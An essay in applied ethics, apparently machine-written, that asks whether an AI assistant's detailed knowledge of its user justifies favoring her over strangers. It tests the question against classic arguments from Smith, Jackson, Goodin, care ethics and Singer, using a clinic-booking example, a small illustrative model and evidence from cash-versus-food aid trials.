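# Local knowledge of a principal's needs as a reason for AI agents to favor their principals

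## The claim and the terms it uses

AI assistants are programs that carry out tasks for a person who instructs them in ordinary language. Much of what they do, such as booking a table or disputing a bill, also affects people the assistant has never dealt with. According to an old argument in ethics, we should take special care of those close to us because we know best what they need. This argument seems to apply to an assistant that has kept notes on one person for a long time.

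Suppose a woman has used the same assistant for a year. It has arranged her travel, her prescriptions and several medical visits, and its records show that she had to cancel most of her afternoon appointments because of her work shifts. She asks it to get her into her clinic this week. It calls, and the receptionist says that the only early slot left is on Thursday and that another patient has asked about it but has not yet confirmed. The assistant has no record of this patient and does not know what his complaint is or whether he could come in the afternoon. It takes the slot for its user.

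Voice agents already make calls like this. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) mention agents in the Qwen app and in Honor's YOYO that place restaurant and appointment calls for consumers.

The claim is that the assistant should favor her because it knows her needs best. Other defenses of the assistant are that she asked it to, that it works for her, and that the other patient was slow to confirm. "Best" can mean that the assistant knows her needs better than anyone else does, including the receptionist, or that it knows her needs better than it knows the other patient's. If he has an assistant too, each assistant may know its own user better than the other assistant does. That is some reason to let each look after its own user, but it doesn't settle who should have Thursday morning. An agent that has to choose between two people needs the second comparison, between what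 it knows about her and what it knows about him.

### What the assistant has to go on

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. An agent, in this definition, perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy and toward a goal. In the paper's example, which is much like the clinic call, a user asks for a restaurant table. The assistant lacks the details, so it asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, comes back with options and fills in the restaurant's booking form.

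They also separate personal assistants, which have a single user, from semi-personal ones, which a family or small firm shares, and impersonal ones, which serve anyone. The woman's assistant is personal. If the clinic ran an impersonal booking assistant, both patients would be its users, so it would have no single user to favor.

Most current assistants run on a large language model. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, mainly from the internet, and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves like a helper. The training gives it general information about people, such as what patients tend to want early appointments for and which symptoms get worse with waiting. This information applies to both the woman and the stranger. The current conversation adds what she has asked for and what the receptionist has told the assistant.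 Many products also keep records of a user from one conversation to the next, and here those records hold a year of her cancellations and complaints. The assistant has only its training and one remark over the telephone to go on for the other patient.

Here, the assistant "knows" something about her if the information is available to it and affects what it does. The claim does not depend on whether the assistant understands the information.

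### Principal and third party

The word *principal* comes from agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. A principal is the person an AI agent acts for, usually its user. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses the word more broadly for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. That includes Anthropic itself and the businesses that build on the model, as well as users. The narrower sense is enough for the clinic case, where the woman is the principal.

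A *third party* is anyone affected by the agent's action who is not its principal. Li and Shi use a separate term, *counterparty*, for the person an agent talks to on its principal's behalf, whose interests may conflict with the principal's. The receptionist is a counterparty. The other patient is a *stranger*, a third party about whom the agent has no individual record. Unlike the receptionist, he is not in the conversation and cannot speak up for himself.

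Sources differ on how an assistant should take the stranger's interests into account. Anthropic wants Claude to care directly about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. *AI loyalty* (2020), an early proposal that assistants should be loyal to their users, responds to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's objection that a loyal assistant might obey the law and still violate social norms. It replies that an advanced assistant would take others into account because its user would. On this view, the woman's assistant should be ready to give up her place to someone sicker if she would do so herself, but the reply offers the stranger little if she would not.

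Loyalty is also the obvious alternative to knowledge as an explanation of what the assistant did. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for individuals, takes five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to the authority the principal granted, confidentiality, candor and diligence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal rule that an agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit", and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law. These duties come with the role, so an assistant that the woman installed this morning would have the same ones as an assistant with a year of records. If the assistant may take the slot simply because it is her agent, its knowledge of her plays no part in the justification. A reason based on knowledge would be weak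 on the first day and could strengthen only as the assistant learned more.

### Partiality and special obligation

*Partiality* is giving one person's interests more weight or attention than the equal interests of others. If a woman with chest pains and a man who wants a form signed both ask for the same doctor's appointment, giving it to her is not partial, because her interest is greater. It would be partial if they had the same need and hers counted for more because it was hers.

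The assistant can also give more attention to one person's needs without giving them more weight. It might look up her shifts, ask the clinic about Friday and check whether a nurse could see her instead, and do none of this for the man, while still counting his need as equal to hers.

*The Ethics of Partiality* (Lange 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, defines partiality more narrowly, as the special concern we show for ourselves and for people with whom we have a special personal relationship. To apply that definition, one first has to settle whether a user and an assistant have such a relationship, which the broader definition leaves open. Lange lists relationships with AI among the topics that philosophers have only begun to discuss.

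A *special obligation* is a duty that someone has toward particular people because of a relation to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts such duties with natural duties, which all persons owe to all others regardless of relation. The usual examples are duties to friends, relatives and people to whom one has made a promise. Partiality is a way of treating people that a special obligation could require.

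Lange separates required partiality from partiality that is permissible but not required. For example, you may be permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend when you could have given five to a stranger, and on this view you would also do no wrong by choosing the stranger. Under required partiality, if you can help only your sister or a stranger, you may have to help your sister even if her need is less urgent.

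The claim about the clinic uses the word "should", so it means that the assistant is required to favor the user. A weaker claim would be that the assistant *may* favor her. But philosophers who defend such permissions mostly want to protect a person's room to lead her own life, and an assistant has no such life to protect. (*AI loyalty* advises against building assistants with interests of their own.) The assistant's permission would presumably have to come from the user's freedom to want the slot for herself, and that argument would hold just as well if the assistant knew nothing else about her.

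### Knowing how, having a reason, and putting someone first

The step from "the agent knows its principal's needs" to "the agent should favor its principal" skips over three different things that are easy to confuse.

*Knowing how to help someone* means knowing which actions would serve their needs. The assistant knows from the records of cancelled afternoons that it should ask for Thursday at eight rather than Wednesday at three. If the clinic had had ten early slots free, this knowledge would have been enough to decide what to do, and no one would have been worse off.

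*Having a reason to help someone* comes from that person's need. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, you are sitting in a bar and know that someone has poisoned your neighbor's drink. You must warn her. Your seat and your knowledge make this possible, but the basic explanation of why you must is that she is a person in danger. Anyone else who knew would have the same duty. In the same way, the other patient's illness, whatever it is, is a reason to help him. The assistant's ignorance makes it harder to act on that reason or judge its strength, but does not cancel it.

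*Having a reason to put someone before others* depends on how that person compares with the others, so facts about one person alone rarely settle it. A pharmacist who has filled one customer's prescriptions for twenty years knows his needs far better than those of the stranger ahead of him in the queue, but she still serves the stranger first.

The same separation appears when someone tries to build a system that favors people. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, observes that memory and personalization change what a conversational system knows about a user but not whom it prioritizes, so he had to add a separate rule for priority. The rule guarantees every user a minimum level of service and divides the rest in proportion to a weight, which rises with the number of turns in the relationship and with a stored "trust" score. In his worked example, a user with forty turns and a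 trust score of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.77, while a newcomer with four turns and a score of 0.1 has about 0.03. The long-standing user gets most of the extra service, and the newcomer gets roughly the minimum.

The users in this design compete with one another inside one system, whereas the stranger at the clinic is nobody's user. The trust score goes up mainly with the length of the user's messages, so the weight records how much someone has talked to the system. If an engineer set the weight to zero for everyone, the system would keep all its information about its old users but would no longer favor any of them.

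Knowledge can still affect who should come first if one adds a further premise. The usual premise is that help should go where it will do the most good, and that it does more good when the helper knows the person. The kind of reason this gives the assistant depends on a distinction philosophers draw among the grounds for favoring anyone.

### Reasons from the relationship and derivative reasons

Some reasons to favor a person come from the relationship itself. If I promised to remind you that you have given up alcohol for Lent, I have a reason to do so that the other people at the table lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that gives this example treats the promise as part of the basic explanation of the duty, whereas in the case of the poisoned drink, knowledge only made it possible to carry out a duty that existed anyway.

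A *derivative reason* holds only because following it serves a more basic aim, such as doing the most good. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results alone, can offer reasons of this kind for looking after our friends, since we are well placed to help them and our efforts are more likely to succeed. This advice often agrees with common sense, but not when a stranger would gain slightly more. If I can give my friend x units of good or a stranger x + 1, the consequentialist tells me to help the stranger, unless doing so would damage the friendship or my character in the long run. A reason that comes from the relationship itself need not give way to one extra unit, and it still counts in the friend's favor even when something larger outweighs it, whereas a derivative reason no longer counts at all once the aim behind it favors the stranger.

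Suppose the receptionist adds that the other patient has an operation on Friday and must see a doctor first. If the assistant favored the woman only because it expected to do more good that way, it no longer has a reason to favor her. If it favored her because of some bond between them, it still has that reason, though the other patient's need may well outweigh it.

Another way to tell the two apart is to ask who else would have the reason. On the encyclopedia entry's definition, a reason is agent-neutral if anyone else in a position to act on it would necessarily have it too, and agent-relative otherwise. Applying this test to human beings usually takes some imagination, since nobody can hand over twenty years of acquaintance, but it is nearly practical with an assistant because someone can copy the records. If knowledge is what justifies favoring the woman, then a second assistant that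 works for somebody else would have as much reason to favor her as the first once it received her whole file. If that conclusion seems absurd, then something other than knowledge, most likely the fact that the first assistant works for her, made favoring her seem justified.

The claim about the clinic is derivative as worded, since it gives knowledge as the ground. Philosophers disagree about whether all special duties are derivative. Those whom Lange calls reductionists trace them back to more general duties, as Robert Goodin does in grounding them in people's vulnerability to our choices. Non-reductionists hold that some special duties can't be traced back in this way. Lange judges the debate to be at an impasse, but it doesn't need to be settled here. Someone who defends the assistant's favoring the clinic by appeal to what it knows has already taken the reductionist side for this case,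 whatever she thinks about duties to sisters and friends.

She also takes on a consequence that Lange draws for derivative accounts in general, which is that they require partiality when impartial morality calls for it and otherwise give no permission for it. An assistant that followed the argument strictly would give the two patients' needs equal weight and choose the woman by estimating where the slot would do more good. It might pay much more attention to her while deciding, but it would have to change its answer mid-call if the receptionist told it enough about the man to reverse that estimate.

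## The argument from knowledge in moral philosophy

Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries that we should look after the people around us because we understand their needs. Most of those who argued this way also believed that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and they wanted to explain why a good person may still spend most of her effort on a few people. In steps, the argument is:

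1. We should help where we can expect our help to do the most good, and everyone's good counts equally.
2. Help does more good when the helper knows what the other person needs.
3. We know the needs of people close to us better than the needs of strangers.
4. So, other things being equal, we can expect to do more good by helping people close to us.
5. So, other things being equal, we should help people close to us before strangers.

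For an AI agent, "people close to us" becomes "its principal".

The words "other things being equal" cover how badly each person needs help, what it takes to provide the help, and whether someone else will give it if we don't. The woman's assistant knows which appointment times suit her, but this isn't evidence that she is sicker than the other patient. The argument also relies on two factual claims, that help works better when the helper knows the person and that we know those close to us better, and either could be false in a particular case. The opening premise is a moral claim, and philosophers who think that friendship matters in itself reject it or add to it.

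### Adam Smith and Sidgwick

Adam Smith gave an early version of the argument in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in a part he added for the 1790 edition. He thought that we can wish every creature in the universe well but can rarely do anything for people outside our own country. In his view, the happiness of the universe is God's business, while man has the humbler job of caring for himself, his family, his friends and his country, which suits the weakness of his powers and "the narrowness of his comprehension". He also observed that a man knows better how things are likely to affect the members of his own household than how they will affect most other people.

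Smith thought that the wisdom behind human affections had directed each person's attention to the part of mankind "most within the sphere both of his abilities and of his understanding", so he didn't expect anyone to work out where their help would do the most good. An AI assistant's priorities are designed too, but its developers can't assume that Providence has made sure those priorities are good.

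Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, made the argument without appealing to Providence. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that most people, "from limitation either of power or knowledge", can't do much good to more than a very small number of others, and he concluded that their main benevolent impulses had better be limited to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations sets out his other reasons. Wider benevolence grows from our natural affection for a few people, and if we stifled that affection we would have little left to set against self-love. People also come to expect this affection to guide us, and it hurts them when it doesn't. An assistant has no natural affections to stifle, though its user may well come to rely on it. That would give it a reason not to disappoint her, but the reason would come from her expectations, not from what the assistant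 knows.

Sidgwick mentions power and knowledge together, but a person can have one without the other. John Stuart Mill's argument was about power. He thought only one person in a thousand ever has the chance to do good on a large scale, so everyone else need only attend to the interests of a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) replies that we have considerably more power to affect strangers' lives than people did in Mill's day. It quotes Susan Wolf, who calls the happiness that a well-rounded life brings to oneself and one's neighbors "pathetically small" beside what one could do for the sick and the starving. That is a good answer to Mill, but someone who can now send money anywhere may still not know what to spend it on.

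### Jackson's doctor and police inspector

The modern version of the argument comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), which argues that we should judge an action by the results the agent could expect given her beliefs, not by its actual results. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by how likely she thinks it is, then adds up the products. She picks the option with the highest total.

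He illustrates this with a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though one of the other two would give the best result.

Helping a stranger can be a little like choosing between B and C. Some present may delight him more than anything you could buy your sister, but you don't know what it is, and you do know what your sister likes. But a bad present doesn't kill anyone. Ignorance lowers the good we can expect to do only to the extent that a wrong guess wastes the help or does harm. An early appointment would probably be useful to the other patient whatever his complaint is.

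Jackson's second example in support of concentrating on a small group is a police inspector who has to control the crowd at a soccer match. She could tell her officers to roam through the crowd and do good wherever they can, on the ground that every spectator matters equally, or she could give each officer a sector. With sectors, the officers don't get in each other's way, no part of the crowd goes unwatched, and each officer learns what is going on in her sector and where trouble is likely to start. An officer doesn't think that the spectators in her sector matter more than the others, and she may leave it if things are going badly elsewhere and another officer would make a big difference there.

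Only one of the advantages of sectors concerns knowledge, and the officer gets that knowledge by working in the sector. She may have known nothing about anyone there when the inspector assigned her to it. So the example is a good argument for continuing to look after the same people, but a poor one for choosing them in the first place.

It also depends on the large factual claim that the world goes better if most people concentrate on those close to them. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2003) calls Jackson's claims about this "bold" and tries to do without them. The writer says that if they had to choose a world without knowing who they would be in it, they would choose one where parents love their children and pay them special attention over one where everyone tries to maximize total happiness. The writer infers that such attention is permissible and perhaps obligatory. This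 argument avoids the factual claim, but its evidence is one writer's preference about parents. People might choose differently for AI assistants, since everyone would sometimes be the person whom someone else's assistant doesn't favor.

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a paper on decisions under deep uncertainty, gives ignorance a bigger role than Jackson does. Jackson's agent still counts a stranger whose needs she can only guess at. Under one of the paper's proposals, "bottom-up bracketing", an agent sets aside everyone for whom she is clueless about which option would be best, and decides by what is best for the rest. The assistant can't set aside the other patient on this basis, because it isn't clueless about him in this sense. He asked for Thursday morning, so he would presumably be better off with it, and the assistant just doesn't know how much better off. The proposal also conflicts with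 the rule that we should prefer an option that is better whatever the facts are.

### Goodin's lifeguard

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, asks why a state owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. He argues that special duties are general duties that a community has assigned to particular people because the work gets done better that way. Everyone has a duty to save a drowning swimmer. But if hundreds of people on a beach all swam out, they would get in each other's way and more people would drown, so the beach has a lifeguard, and the duty falls on her.

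Goodin gives several reasons for dividing duties this way. People get better at a task when they specialize in it, and some processes, such as a trial, work only if each person has an advocate. He also cites "lumpiness in the information required to do a good job" and the limit on how many cases one person can keep in mind. He doesn't define lumpiness, but his hospital example suggests what he means. Patients do better when each has their own doctor than when all the doctors divide their time equally among all the patients. A doctor who has read only a tenth of a patient's history is less than a tenth as useful as the patient's own doctor, and may be dangerous.

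Goodin adds that some doctors are better than others, but a patient is better off with any one of them than with all of them at once. The hospital can pick a doctor who doesn't yet know the patient, as long as that doctor will then get to know him.

Goodin separates the reasons for appointing someone from the source of that person's duty. Some people make better lifeguards than others, and whoever runs the beach should appoint them for that reason. Once they are appointed, their special responsibility comes wholly from the appointment and "not at all from any facts about why they were appointed". A stronger swimmer who happens to be sunbathing doesn't have that responsibility. If the lifeguard turns out to be bad at the job, whoever makes the appointments should replace her. Until then, other people should let her do her work unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent.

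On this view, the assistant's year of records may be an excellent reason for the woman not to switch to another. But the assistant's duty to her would come from her having put it in charge of her affairs. A second assistant that received a copy of her file would have no such duty, because nobody has appointed it to look after her.

The woman chose her assistant for herself, though, whereas a lifeguard is appointed on behalf of everyone who might drown. In Goodin's model, special duties get all their force from general ones, so her choice obliges the assistant to favor her only if giving people such assistants is a good way of looking after everyone. He stresses that such an arrangement can fail to do this, for instance when some people have no protector at all.

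Goodin's model also limits what the favored person can ask for. Because special duties derive from general ones, the general ones can override them, at least "at the margins, or in exceptional circumstances". Being responsible for some people also does not give anyone more license to harm others. Goodin takes his evidence from international law, under which a state has to do more for its citizens than for foreigners but has to be more careful not to harm foreigners. For example, a state may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, at the expense of its own citizens downstream, but it may not dam a river that flows into another country at the expense of the people there.

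On this model, the assistant could search harder for an appointment for the woman than for anyone else, but it couldn't trick the clinic into cancelling the other patient's booking. The actual case falls between these, because the other patient has asked about Thursday but hasn't confirmed. One could describe taking the slot either as getting something for her or as taking something from him.

### Care as a way of finding out

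The versions of the argument so far assume that the helper has her knowledge before she helps. Care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, instead traces that knowledge to the relation between someone who cares and someone who receives care. In *Caring* (1984), Noddings describes the carer as engrossed in the other person and open to how things are for him, and she thinks that care is complete only when he in some way receives it. The political theorist Joan Tronto holds that care begins with attentiveness, or noticing a need, and ends with responsiveness to how the person takes the help.

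A mother learns to tell a hungry cry from a tired one by trying something and seeing whether it settles the baby. She could not have had that knowledge in advance, and it would be hard to write down. An AI assistant learns in a similar way when it books an eight o'clock appointment and records that its user kept it.

Treating someone well may take sensitivity to her needs and values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality points out, and an agent doesn't acquire that sensitivity just by lacking prejudices. An unbiased judge might still not notice that a witness is frightened.

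If care ethicists are right about this, the argument from knowledge risks being circular. We know some people better because we have given them more attention, and the argument then treats that knowledge as a reason to give them more. A teacher might spend most of her time on the pupils she understands best, and understand them best because she has spent that time on them. The pupils she neglects could fairly complain. Similarly, the assistant knows little about the other patient partly because no one has assigned it to attend to him. Knowledge can't justify the attention that produced it, but it can be a reason to continue that attention, since starting again with someone new can be wasteful. This is why patients like to keep their doctors.

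Care ethicists can accept this because they don't derive the duty to care from how well informed the carer is. Their difficulty is with people far away. Noddings held that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, since she could not complete that care without abandoning people she was already obliged to care for. Many readers found this hard to accept. She did think we owe a response to a stranger who turns up in front of us, but it is unclear whether that includes a man the receptionist mentions in passing.

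### Singer's aid workers

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, took the opposite view of distance. Writing while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care, he argued that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He held that it makes no difference whether the person we can help is a neighbor's child ten yards away or a Bengali whose name we will never know.

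Singer concedes that we may be better able to judge what a person near us needs, and perhaps to provide it. If so, he writes, this would be "a reason for helping those near to us first", and it may once have justified more concern for the poor of one's own town than for famine victims in India. But he argues that instant communication and fast transport have changed the situation. Relief organizations have expert observers on the spot, who can direct a donation to a refugee in Bengal "almost as effectively" as the donor could get it to a neighbor.

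So Singer accepts that knowledge matters but denies that we still know better how to help people near us. The donor can rely on what the aid worker knows about the refugee. This works very well when people need food, shelter and medicine, but less well when a need is peculiar to one person. A father who knows that his daughter panics at the dentist unless he talks about football has an advantage that no relief organization could replace. Singer is also arguing about distance rather than acquaintance, and the child ten yards away may be as much a stranger as the refugee.

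This limits the argument from knowledge to smaller, more personal needs, where it is most convincing but the least is at stake. Talking about football at the dentist is worth doing, but hardly if a refugee goes without dinner as a result.

The assistant can draw on other people's knowledge more easily than Singer's donors can. It is already talking to a receptionist who has spoken to the other patient, and that patient could say how urgent his complaint is. Its ignorance of his needs is much easier to remedy than a Londoner's ignorance of Bengal in 1971, so it is less of an excuse.

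### When the stranger would gain slightly more

The argument from knowledge gives no support for favoring someone when the giver is well informed about both people and a stranger would gain slightly more. Critics treat this as an objection to any derivative reason for favoring people. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the philosopher Michael Smith imagines that Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more from what he bought, and that the consequences are otherwise the same, but he gives the money to his child. Many people would do the same and see nothing wrong with it. The argument from knowledge can't defend Bloggs's choice, because he knows what the child and the stranger would each do with the money.

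Jackson replies that we are rarely in Bloggs's position. Usually we don't know what the stranger would gain, and over a lifetime a person who concentrates on a few others will do more good than one who keeps looking for slightly needier people. But he has to concede the clear case, just as the police officer should leave her sector when she could obviously do much more elsewhere. This concession is a problem for anyone who thinks that Bloggs was right, though less of one for someone who only wants a rule for agents that are usually ignorant about strangers.

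Peter Railton (1984) replies differently. In one of his examples, a husband makes an extra trip to see his wife, who lives in another city, because she seems low that week. The fare would do more good if he gave it to a charity that digs wells. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" doesn't calculate which choice would do more good on such occasions. He has formed the dispositions of a loving husband, because people with them do more good in the long run than people who always calculate. He would change his way of life if he came to think it indefensible.

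Critics object that, by Railton's own standard, the trip is still wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations quotes Richard Arneson, who sees no paradox in saying that we should sometimes become friends even though friendship disposes us to do wrong. But most people don't think of friendship as a source of wrongdoing, even blameless wrongdoing. *The Special Obligations Objection*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, accepts that a good disposition can lead to wrong acts. If you can save either your own child or five others, it argues, the right act is to save the five, but the right attitude is to love your child, which will probably lead you to save her. Derek Parfit called acts like saving her blameless wrongdoing.

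Railton's reply depends on the value of close relationships, which human beings can't have while calculating the benefits, and has little to do with knowledge. Developers might be able to build an assistant that works hard for its user but gives way when it has clear evidence that someone else needs the slot more. If they could, there would be no need to excuse the cases where it doesn't give way. But developers have imperfect control over how models behave, and a simple habit of loyalty might produce fewer bad mistakes than a habit of weighing everyone's needs on thin evidence. In that case, the reason for the habit of loyalty would be the limits of training, not how well the assistant knows its user.

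Michael Smith reads the objection as a worry that if many of us tried to maximize the general good, we would have to give up the projects that make our lives worth living, and everyone would end up worse off. An AI assistant has no such projects to lose by being impartial, but its user might lose a good deal.

### The relationship itself as the ground

In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save only one of two people, a great public benefactor or a member of your family. He said you should save the benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the word "my". In Goodin's retelling the relative is your mother, and he notes that few people have ever been able to accept Godwin's answer calmly.

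Knowledge can't explain why people balk at saving the benefactor instead of their mother. You know your mother far better than you know the benefactor, but both need the same thing, which is to get out of the house. If you should save your mother, it must be because she is your mother. Non-reductionists such as Samuel Scheffler, Niko Kolodny and Diane Jeske accept this. Their main argument is that this view fits how we think. When a friend is in trouble, we help because she is our friend, not to make the world a better place.

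Scheffler argues that we have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and that valuing a relationship in this way partly means seeing it as a source of reasons. He concludes that we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests this with the example of a neighborhood book club that counts everyone on the west side of town as a member. You might have reason to value belonging to it, but it is odd to say that you fail in your obligations if you stay at home. The same doubt applies to AI assistants. A user may well value her assistant, but someone would have to show that their relationship is the kind that creates obligations.

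Utilitarians reply that partiality of this kind can defeat itself. *The Special Obligations Objection* repeats a case from Parfit in which two parents each choose between giving their own child a small benefit and enabling the other parent to give the other child a larger one. Each does better for her own child by choosing the small benefit, whatever the other does, so if both are partial, both children end up with less than they could have had. The chapter also asks how many other children's lives it would take to outweigh your own child's, and why that number. Someone who favors her own child for derivative reasons can answer that the number should be whichever does the most good. That answer isn't available to someone who thinks the relationship itself justifies partiality, though she may reply that many sound moral judgments have vague boundaries.

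Simon Keller's account of what grown children owe their parents comes closest to combining the two approaches. He argues that parents and children can give each other goods that neither could get from anyone else. Being uniquely placed to give someone an important good is a reason to give it, and the relationship strengthens that reason. Intimate knowledge is plausibly one of the things that makes a child's company irreplaceable, so here it is part of the basis for the duty. The Stanford entry raises the possibility that this reduces to consequentialism, since the reason seems to lie in the benefits. Keller's account also fits assistants badly, because another assistant with a copy of the same file could do most of what the woman's assistant does for her.

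## When better knowledge should tip the choice

The argument from knowledge applies only when other things are equal, and they rarely are. The philosophers who make it seldom say how much needier a stranger has to be before he should be helped first. That depends on how much more good the knowledge lets the helper do, and simple arithmetic can show how.

### A small model

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the clinic has a nurse free for an hour and, improbably, lets the woman's assistant decide which patient the nurse helps and how. The nurse could check the patient's medicines, change a dressing, explain test results, fill in an insurance form or arrange a visit to a specialist. The assistant can therefore help one of two people in one of five ways.

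For each person, let *m* be the mean benefit of the possible ways of helping, *s* the standard deviation of those benefits, and *K* the number of ways. A sicker patient has a higher *m*. The benefits are independent and normally distributed, so about two thirds of them lie within *s* of *m*. The assistant has only an estimate of each benefit. Let *r* be the correlation between its estimates and the true benefits, which is 0 if the assistant is guessing and 1 if it ranks the options perfectly.

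The assistant chooses the way that looks best. The highest of *K* random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, *c* standard deviations above the mean, where *c* is 0 for one draw, 0.564 for two, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. With perfect estimates, the assistant would gain all of that. With imperfect ones, the option that looks best is often partly a lucky overestimate, and its true benefit lies on average only *r* times as far above the mean. So:

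expected benefit = *m* + *r* × *s* × *c*

Animal breeders have long used a formula of the same form. A breeder can't see an animal's genetic merit, so she selects by what she can measure. Hazel (1943) calculated the genetic gain from selecting on an index of several traits by multiplying the selected group's average superiority on the index, the correlation between the index and true merit, and the spread in true merit. Walsh (2016) derives a general version in lecture notes, in which the correlation measures the accuracy of the selection.

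Suppose the woman has a mean of 20 and the assistant, with its year of records, has an *r* of 0.6 for her. With *s* at 10 and five ways of helping, she can expect 20 + 0.6 × 10 × 1.163, or 26.98. The other patient is slightly sicker, with a mean of 22, but the assistant has only the receptionist's remark to go on, so its *r* for him is 0.2 and he can expect 24.33. The nurse should go to the woman, although the man would gain more from a randomly chosen task. If he were much sicker, with a mean of 30, he could expect 32.33, and the nurse should go to him.

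The two are equal when the man's mean is 24.65. The assistant's knowledge gives the woman an advantage of 4.65 units, which is the difference between the two values of *r*, multiplied by *s* and *c*. If the man's mean is between 20 and 24.65, that knowledge tips the choice in her favor. Above 24.65, it doesn't change who gets the nurse.

The head start also shrinks if the man's needs are harder to guess and more depends on guessing them, because even weak knowledge of him is then worth more. If the benefits of the five tasks had a spread of 30 for him, an *r* of 0.2 would add 6.98 to his mean, as much as an *r* of 0.6 adds to hers.

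In the original clinic case, the only thing to give was the early slot on Thursday, so *c* is 0 and the formula reduces to *m*. The assistant's records can then matter only by showing how much the slot is worth to her. They show that she cancels afternoon appointments because of her shifts, which raises her mean. But they might also show that she only wants a routine prescription renewed and could easily wait, which would lower it.

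### Needs that everyone shares

If *s* falls from 10 to 1, the woman's head start falls from 4.65 to 0.47. She can then expect 20.70 and the slightly sicker man 22.23, so he should get the nurse.

Here *s* should count only the differences that general knowledge doesn't already settle. A village with a polluted well will gain far more from clean water than from a piano, but an engineer who has never been there can see this, and a lifelong neighbor could hardly choose better. Clean water has a very high *m* and a low *s*. By contrast, knowing that a child calms down at the dentist when someone talks about football is useful only because other children don't.

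Food is a good test because everyone needs it but tastes differ. Economists call a gift of goods infra-marginal if it is no more than the recipient would have bought with the same value in cash. Such a gift works like cash, because she can buy less of that item and spend the savings on something else. In *Testing Paternalism*, Cunha (2012) studied a program that the Mexican government tried out in about 200 poor rural villages in 2003. Some villages received a monthly basket of about ten foods, including beans, rice, oil and powdered milk, others received cash, and a control group received nothing.

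After adjusting for the basket's higher market value, Cunha could not distinguish the basket's effect on total food consumption from that of cash. Families would have eaten most of the beans anyway. Much of the powdered milk was more than they would have bought, and some households reported using less than they received. The extra milk probably explains why people who got the basket took in more iron and zinc, but after a year there was little difference in children's sickness, height, weight or anemia. The basket cost at least 18 percent more to administer than cash. So the government's lack of knowledge about individual families did little harm to their health, because it mostly sent foods that almost everyone there eats.

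A trial in Rwanda gives more direct evidence of how much the best kind of help varies between households. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared a nutrition program called Gikuriro with cash transfers of about the same cost in 248 villages. Household characteristics chosen in advance did not significantly predict which households would gain more from the program and which from cash. An earlier version of the paper (2021) also used a machine-learning method to look for such patterns. It found substantial differences between households on any single outcome, such as consumption or savings, but the households that gained most on one outcome were not reliably the ones that gained most on another. Personalized assignment would therefore help a policymaker with one narrow goal, but would bring only modest gains to one with several.

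This is evidence against assuming a large knowledge advantage in aid to the poor, but it isn't conclusive. The trial could detect only differences that its survey data predicted, so it measured something like *r* × *s*, not *s* alone. A neighbor might have known that one mother would never go to the program's classes and that another would give up her job to attend.

### Letting the recipients choose

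The nurse could also ask whoever she visits what they would like her to do, which would make the assistant's skill at guessing irrelevant. Suppose each patient knows their own needs with an *r* of 0.8. With *s* back at 10, the woman can expect 29.30 and the slightly sicker man 31.30. Both do better than when the assistant chose for them, and now the man should come first. Because *r* × *s* × *c* is the same for both, the choice depends only on which patient has the higher mean. The assistant still has to judge whose need is greater, but not which kind of help suits each patient.

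If he doesn't know what is wrong with him, his *r* may be lower than hers, and she regains some of the head start. But that advantage comes from her self-knowledge, so she would have it with any assistant or none.

Cash transfers generally require the donor to know who is poor and leave recipients to decide what to buy. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomized trial in northern Ecuador that varied how much of that decision the donor made. The World Food Programme chose households mostly by a one-page questionnaire about their living conditions, but enrolled all Colombian and mixed-nationality households automatically. In 2011, households received six monthly transfers worth $40 each, as cash, as vouchers for approved foods, or as rice, oil, lentils and canned sardines. All participants received the same nutrition training.

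All three forms improved people's diets. Food raised calories the most, and vouchers raised dietary variety the most. But when Hidrobo and colleagues asked how people would like to receive future transfers, only 9 percent of cash recipients wanted no cash, while 28 percent of food recipients wanted no food and 31 percent of voucher recipients wanted no vouchers. The researchers caution that people may favor whatever form they have already been getting. Delivering a transfer cost $2.99 for cash, $3.27 for vouchers and $11.46 for food, and the researchers estimate that switching from food to cash would have paid for 12 percent more recipients.

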